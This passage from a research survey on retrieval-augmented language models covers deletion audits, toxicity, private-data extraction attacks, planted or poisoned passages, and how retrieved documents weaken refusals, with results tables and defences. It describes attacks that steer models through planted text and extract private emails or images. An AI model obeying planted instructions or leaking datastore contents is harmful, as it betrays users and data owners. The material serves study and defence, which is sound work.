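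Neither design seems to reduce general language ability at these small sizes. The drawbacks are mostly practical: the annotation, the new training run, and the tokens that every lookup adds. Zhao and colleagues' entries also hold less information than a passage. On T-REx, their 355-million-parameter model scored 58.7, while a GPT-2 model of the same size with Wikipedia passages in its prompt scored 75.8. *Co-LMLM* avoids the fixed format, but its index consists of vectors from the model itself. Adapting that index after fine-tuning is still an open problem, similar to REALM's stale index. *KARLA* (2026) adapts the idea for users who already have a database.

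### An audit of deletion in 2026

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked where deleted facts survive. They asked Zhao and colleagues' released 382-million-parameter model for each fact with the database intact, after deleting the fact's entry and all its known aliases, and after the same deletion with retrieval switched off. After deletion, a correct answer without retrieval indicates that the fact is in the weights, while an answer that is correct only with retrieval must have come through the remaining entries.

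In 12,228 tests, the model gave the deleted answer without retrieval only 0.11% of the time. With retrieval on, the result depended on what else the database contained. Besides facts from the released database, Raeesi and Roed tested small databases that they had built to make deletion difficult:

| Database | Correct before deletion (%) | Correct after deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Released with the model | about 46 | 0.7 |
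| One plain entry per fact | about 33 | 3.7 |
| Facts stored only under aliases | about 33 | 6.2 |
| Similar entries with different answers | about 46 | 7.2 |
| Rephrased entries with the same answer | about 33 | 13.6 |

In the last case, the model kept about two-fifths of its original accuracy. After the researchers deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, the model found another entry that listed the city as the "seat of government". The deletion had missed this entry because its subject and relation weren't aliases of those in the deleted one. Similar entries with different answers caused another kind of failure. The model no longer gave the correct capital but answered "New York City", which it took from the entry for the country's largest city.

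Two of the audit's settings affect these numbers. When no entry was similar enough to the query, the system returned the closest one anyway, whereas Zhao and colleagues' standard setting returns "unknown". This probably increased the number of answers recovered from neighbouring entries. With retrieval switched off, the lookup returned "unknown", which may have discouraged the model from using facts stored in its weights. The 0.11% could therefore understate how much the weights store. *Co-LMLM*'s test is stricter in this respect because it prevented lookups altogether and forced the model to answer in plain text.

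Raeesi and Roed have not yet run the audit on the full released database of 54.6 million entries, where a deleted fact may have many more neighbours. They suggest either storing aliases as pointers to a single record, so that one deletion removes them all, or deleting every entry that is similar enough to the target. The second method would remove the "seat of government" entry, but it could easily remove the entry for the country's largest city too.

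## What risks does the datastore add?

A datastore can make a model's output more toxic, reveal private text, let outsiders steer its answers, and weaken its refusals of harmful requests. The effect on toxicity was small in NVIDIA's test of RETRO. The evidence is stronger for leaks from private datastores and for weaker refusals, and both can happen without anyone tampering with the documents.

### Toxic neighbours

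Wang and colleagues compared their 1.5-billion-parameter RETRO with the matching GPT model on RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark in which models continue short texts, some of them toxic. The table shows the percentage of prompts that led to toxic continuations:

| Model | Datastore | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Nontoxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | None | 37 | 74 | 27 |
| RETRO | Pre-training data | 40 | 76 | 30 |
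| RETRO, filtered neighbours | Pre-training data | 39 | 76 | 29 |
| RETRO | Wikipedia | 35 | 73 | 25 |
| RETRO, filtered neighbours | Wikipedia | 35 | 71 | 26 |

RETRO's retriever looks for text that resembles the input, so abusive input tends to retrieve abusive text. Neighbours from the pre-training data had an average toxicity score of 0.177, compared with 0.146 for the model's own continuations and 0.132 for neighbours from Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues suggest that retrieval amplifies toxicity most when the prompt is toxic, but their results barely support this. With the pre-training datastore, the toxicity rate rose by two or three percentage points for both toxic and non-toxic prompts.

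The filtered versions retrieved ten neighbours and kept the two least toxic, which hardly helped. Wang and colleagues think that neighbours further down the list resemble the input less, so the model makes little use of them. If that were the whole explanation, we might expect the rate to return to GPT's 37%. It stayed at 39%, but the difference is too small to settle the question.

Changing the whole datastore to Wikipedia reduced toxicity more than filtering the neighbours did, but the toxicity rate was still 35%. Most of the toxicity evidently comes from the weights and the prompt.

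### What users can extract

A model can repeat the text it retrieves, which is a problem if the datastore is private and the service is public. In *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested this with kNN-LM, using about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron as the private data. They tried to recover text through the kind of interface a public service might offer. They counted the phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses they recovered, and separately the outputs that closely matched a private email:

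| Model | Perplexity | Identifiers recovered | Close reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public GPT-2 | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on the emails | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Public GPT-2 with the emails as datastore | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 with the emails as datastore | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

A private datastore leaked more identifiers than private fine-tuning, but the datastore alone produced slightly fewer close reconstructions than fine-tuning alone. Huang and colleagues' general conclusion that the datastore leaks more is therefore true only of the identifiers. Using the emails for both the datastore and fine-tuning gave the best predictions and the most leakage.

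Identifiers are fairly easy to find and replace. When the researchers replaced them with public ones in both the datastore and the fine-tuning data, they recovered none of the originals, and perplexity rose only to 16.38. When they cleaned only the datastore and the language model had trained on the original emails, they still recovered 16 to 23 identifiers, depending on what replaced the originals.

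Other private content is harder to remove because it follows no simple pattern. Replacing the email datastore with public text reduced the number of close reconstructions only from 656 to 561, because the fine-tuned model had memorised some of the emails. Using public GPT-2 to process the prompts as well reduced the number to 54 but raised perplexity to 31.57. Public GPT-2 without a datastore had lower perplexity and leaked nothing.

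Huang and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to RETRO or Atlas. Similar leaks are plausible because both models have access to the retrieved text, but the experiment doesn't measure them.

Most current systems put retrieved passages in the prompt, where the model can easily quote them. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that such systems can leak their private datastores, although retrieval reduced leakage of the model's training data. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) reports an attack on systems that retrieve images. The attack recovered several hundred exact copies of radiology images or document scans through a public interface, without credentials.

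Some attacks disclose information without recovering a document. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes attacks that test whether a particular document is in the datastore. If the datastore belongs to a clinic, the result could reveal that someone is a patient there.

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) compare four defences in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*. The defences are rejecting suspicious queries, discarding passages that aren't similar enough to the query, telling the model not to reveal private text, and having it summarise passages instead of quoting them. A strict similarity threshold also removes useful passages, and a summary can still contain the private fact.

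These defences may only partly reduce leakage. In *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), the extraction rate was still 24.6% with a threshold that removed about half of the relevant documents. Mixing public documents into the datastore lowered another measure of extraction from 44.2% to 33.5%.

### Who can read each passage

Access control is a more dependable defence because a model can't quote a passage it never receives. Checking permissions before the search is safest, because the system then searches only what the user may read. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites a test in which checking permissions after retrieval still exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries.

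The system also needs reliable permission labels. *ARBITER* (2025) used a language model to decide what each role could access and reached 85% accuracy, which its developers consider too low for deployment. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) points out that when several people share a conversation, the system has to check that all of them are allowed to read a passage.

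Permissions are harder to apply to weights than to a datastore. The same paper proposes giving users access to a fine-tuned model only if they may read all the documents used to fine-tune it. A datastore can apply a separate rule to each document, which is an advantage for an organisation with many levels of access.

The index needs the same protection as the documents. An attacker can turn a stored vector back into most of its original text, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that anyone who can read the vectors can effectively read the documents.

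### Planted and altered passages

Someone who can write to the datastore can change a model's answers without access to its weights. For the attack to work, the retriever must select the planted passage and the reader model must follow it, as models often did in the entity-substitution tests.

For *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open models harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. The models answered 6–26% of the questions correctly without documents, and 41–91% when one of the supplied documents contained the answer. The documents were genuine, but the researchers note that the second condition could represent a planted one. They gave the documents directly to the models, so the result doesn't show how often an attacker could get a passage retrieved.

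The most basic defence is to restrict who can add or edit documents. This only partly works, because ordinary users often need to write to part of a datastore. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that an instruction planted in a low-security document may lead the model to take actions that the document's author has no permission to take.

Other defences are meant to detect planted text. *RAGuard* (2026) trains the retriever to rank fabricated passages lower. The reader then answers once with all the retrieved passages and again with each one removed in turn, much as in Atlas's LOOP loss. If removing a passage changes the answer, that passage had a strong influence, but it may be the only good source. If several planted passages make the same false claim, removing one may change nothing, which is also a limitation of LOOP.

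### Retrieval can weaken refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, usually without retrieved documents in the prompt. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested how well this training holds up with retrieval. They asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the top five Wikipedia paragraphs found by BM25. The table shows the percentage of responses that an automatic judge classified as unsafe:

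| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Documents with harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |
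| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |

Eight of the models became markedly less safe with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's overall rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful documents can't explain most of this, because only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained any, and 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses occurred when the retrieved set contained none. The figures in the last column may partly reflect the questions, since most of the harmful documents were about malware.

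Gemma's low rate probably came from failing to use the passages rather than from detecting danger, because it also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the passages.

An and colleagues found two common patterns in the unsafe responses models gave when the documents were harmless. Sometimes the model put the information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added harmful details from its weights, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that summarising sources differs too much from the situations in safety training, so the model treats the request as an ordinary summary.

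Retrieval didn't weaken every safeguard. An and colleagues optimised adversarial prompts to break Llama-3-8B's refusals without documents, and these prompts mostly failed when they added documents.

### Is it the content or just the presence of documents?

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) also found that models refused less often with retrieval. A single document caused most of the decline, and adding documents or making the search more accurate made little difference. The paper concluded that the effect was largely independent of the retrieved content, but it didn't test irrelevant documents, which would be the most direct way to check that conclusion.

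Two studies from 2026 found that the relevance of retrieved documents affects model safety. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test, all five models gave the fewest unsafe responses when given random harmless documents. Documents on the right topic but without the answer made Qwen-2.5-7B less safe and Phi-4 slightly less safe, while the other three models gave unsafe responses at rates near or below those without documents. These results only partly replicate An and colleagues' result.

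Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found a more general effect in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They gave eight open models 320 harmful requests, along with real web pages, and scored the responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance):

| Page supplied | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Irrelevant | 1.72 |
| Relevant, opposes the harmful act | 2.25 |
| Relevant, supports the harmful act | 2.91 |

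Even pages that warned against the act made the models more likely to help with it. These pages often lacked the harmful details, so the models must have drawn them from their weights. When the researchers masked words specific to the harmful subject, the models refused again. Opposing and supporting pages also differed in length and source, which may explain some of the gap in their effects.

The effect was much smaller in most of the closed models. Opposing pages raised the score by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. All the models in these studies are well behind current ones, so the rates may not apply today.

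In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found that harmful passages in retrieved text can also make models refuse harmless questions.

The defences tested so far are only partly effective. On one of Yu and colleagues' tests, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 88% to 57% with web search and recovered to 78% with safety instructions. Nawal and colleagues screened the pages, but their filter flagged only 39% of those that directly supported the harmful act. Filtering the responses worked better, leaving 5.1% harmful with retrieval and 3.6% without, but it had a false-positive rate of 21–25%.

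### How design changes the risks

Retrieving from Wikipedia instead of general web text made RETRO slightly less toxic, and a fixed, curated collection gives outsiders fewer chances to plant text. But a model may still refuse fewer harmful requests when it retrieves from a curated source. On one set of harmful requests, the Llama model that Yu and colleagues tested refused 82% without retrieval, 65% with Wikipedia and 61–62% with the open web.

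None of these studies directly compares frozen and learned retrievers for safety. A learned retriever could make toxicity worse, because training like REALM's rewards retrieving passages that help predict the text, and a toxic passage may help predict a toxic sentence. But training can also teach a retriever to avoid planted passages, as *RAGuard* tries to do. Neither change can happen in a frozen retriever, because training doesn't update it.

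Nawal and colleagues tested only text in the model's input, not text that enters the network elsewhere. The average harm score was 2.47 when they pasted the page into the prompt, 2.66 when the model fetched it with a tool after receiving the harmful request, and 2.44 when the model fetched it in an earlier turn, before the request. They suggest that a model is less likely to refuse once it has started acting on a request.

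There is no comparable test for RETRO's cross-attention. RETRO's weak use of the encoder might limit the influence of planted passages as well as useful ones, but that is a guess. In kNN-LM, the datastore can contribute at most the weight $\lambda$ to any token's probability. Huang and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ improved predictions but increased leakage. Retrieving more neighbours improved predictions and reduced leakage, because each neighbour had less influence.

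An operator who discovers planted text can disable the datastore if the model still works without it. If a RETRO model was built by adding retrieval to a frozen language model, switching retrieval off restores the original model exactly. Limited-memory models, however, would lose many of their facts. A system could also answer only risky requests without retrieval, but it would first have to recognise them. Switching retrieval off doesn't protect private text that the model has trained on. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2 leaked 28 identifiers without a datastore.
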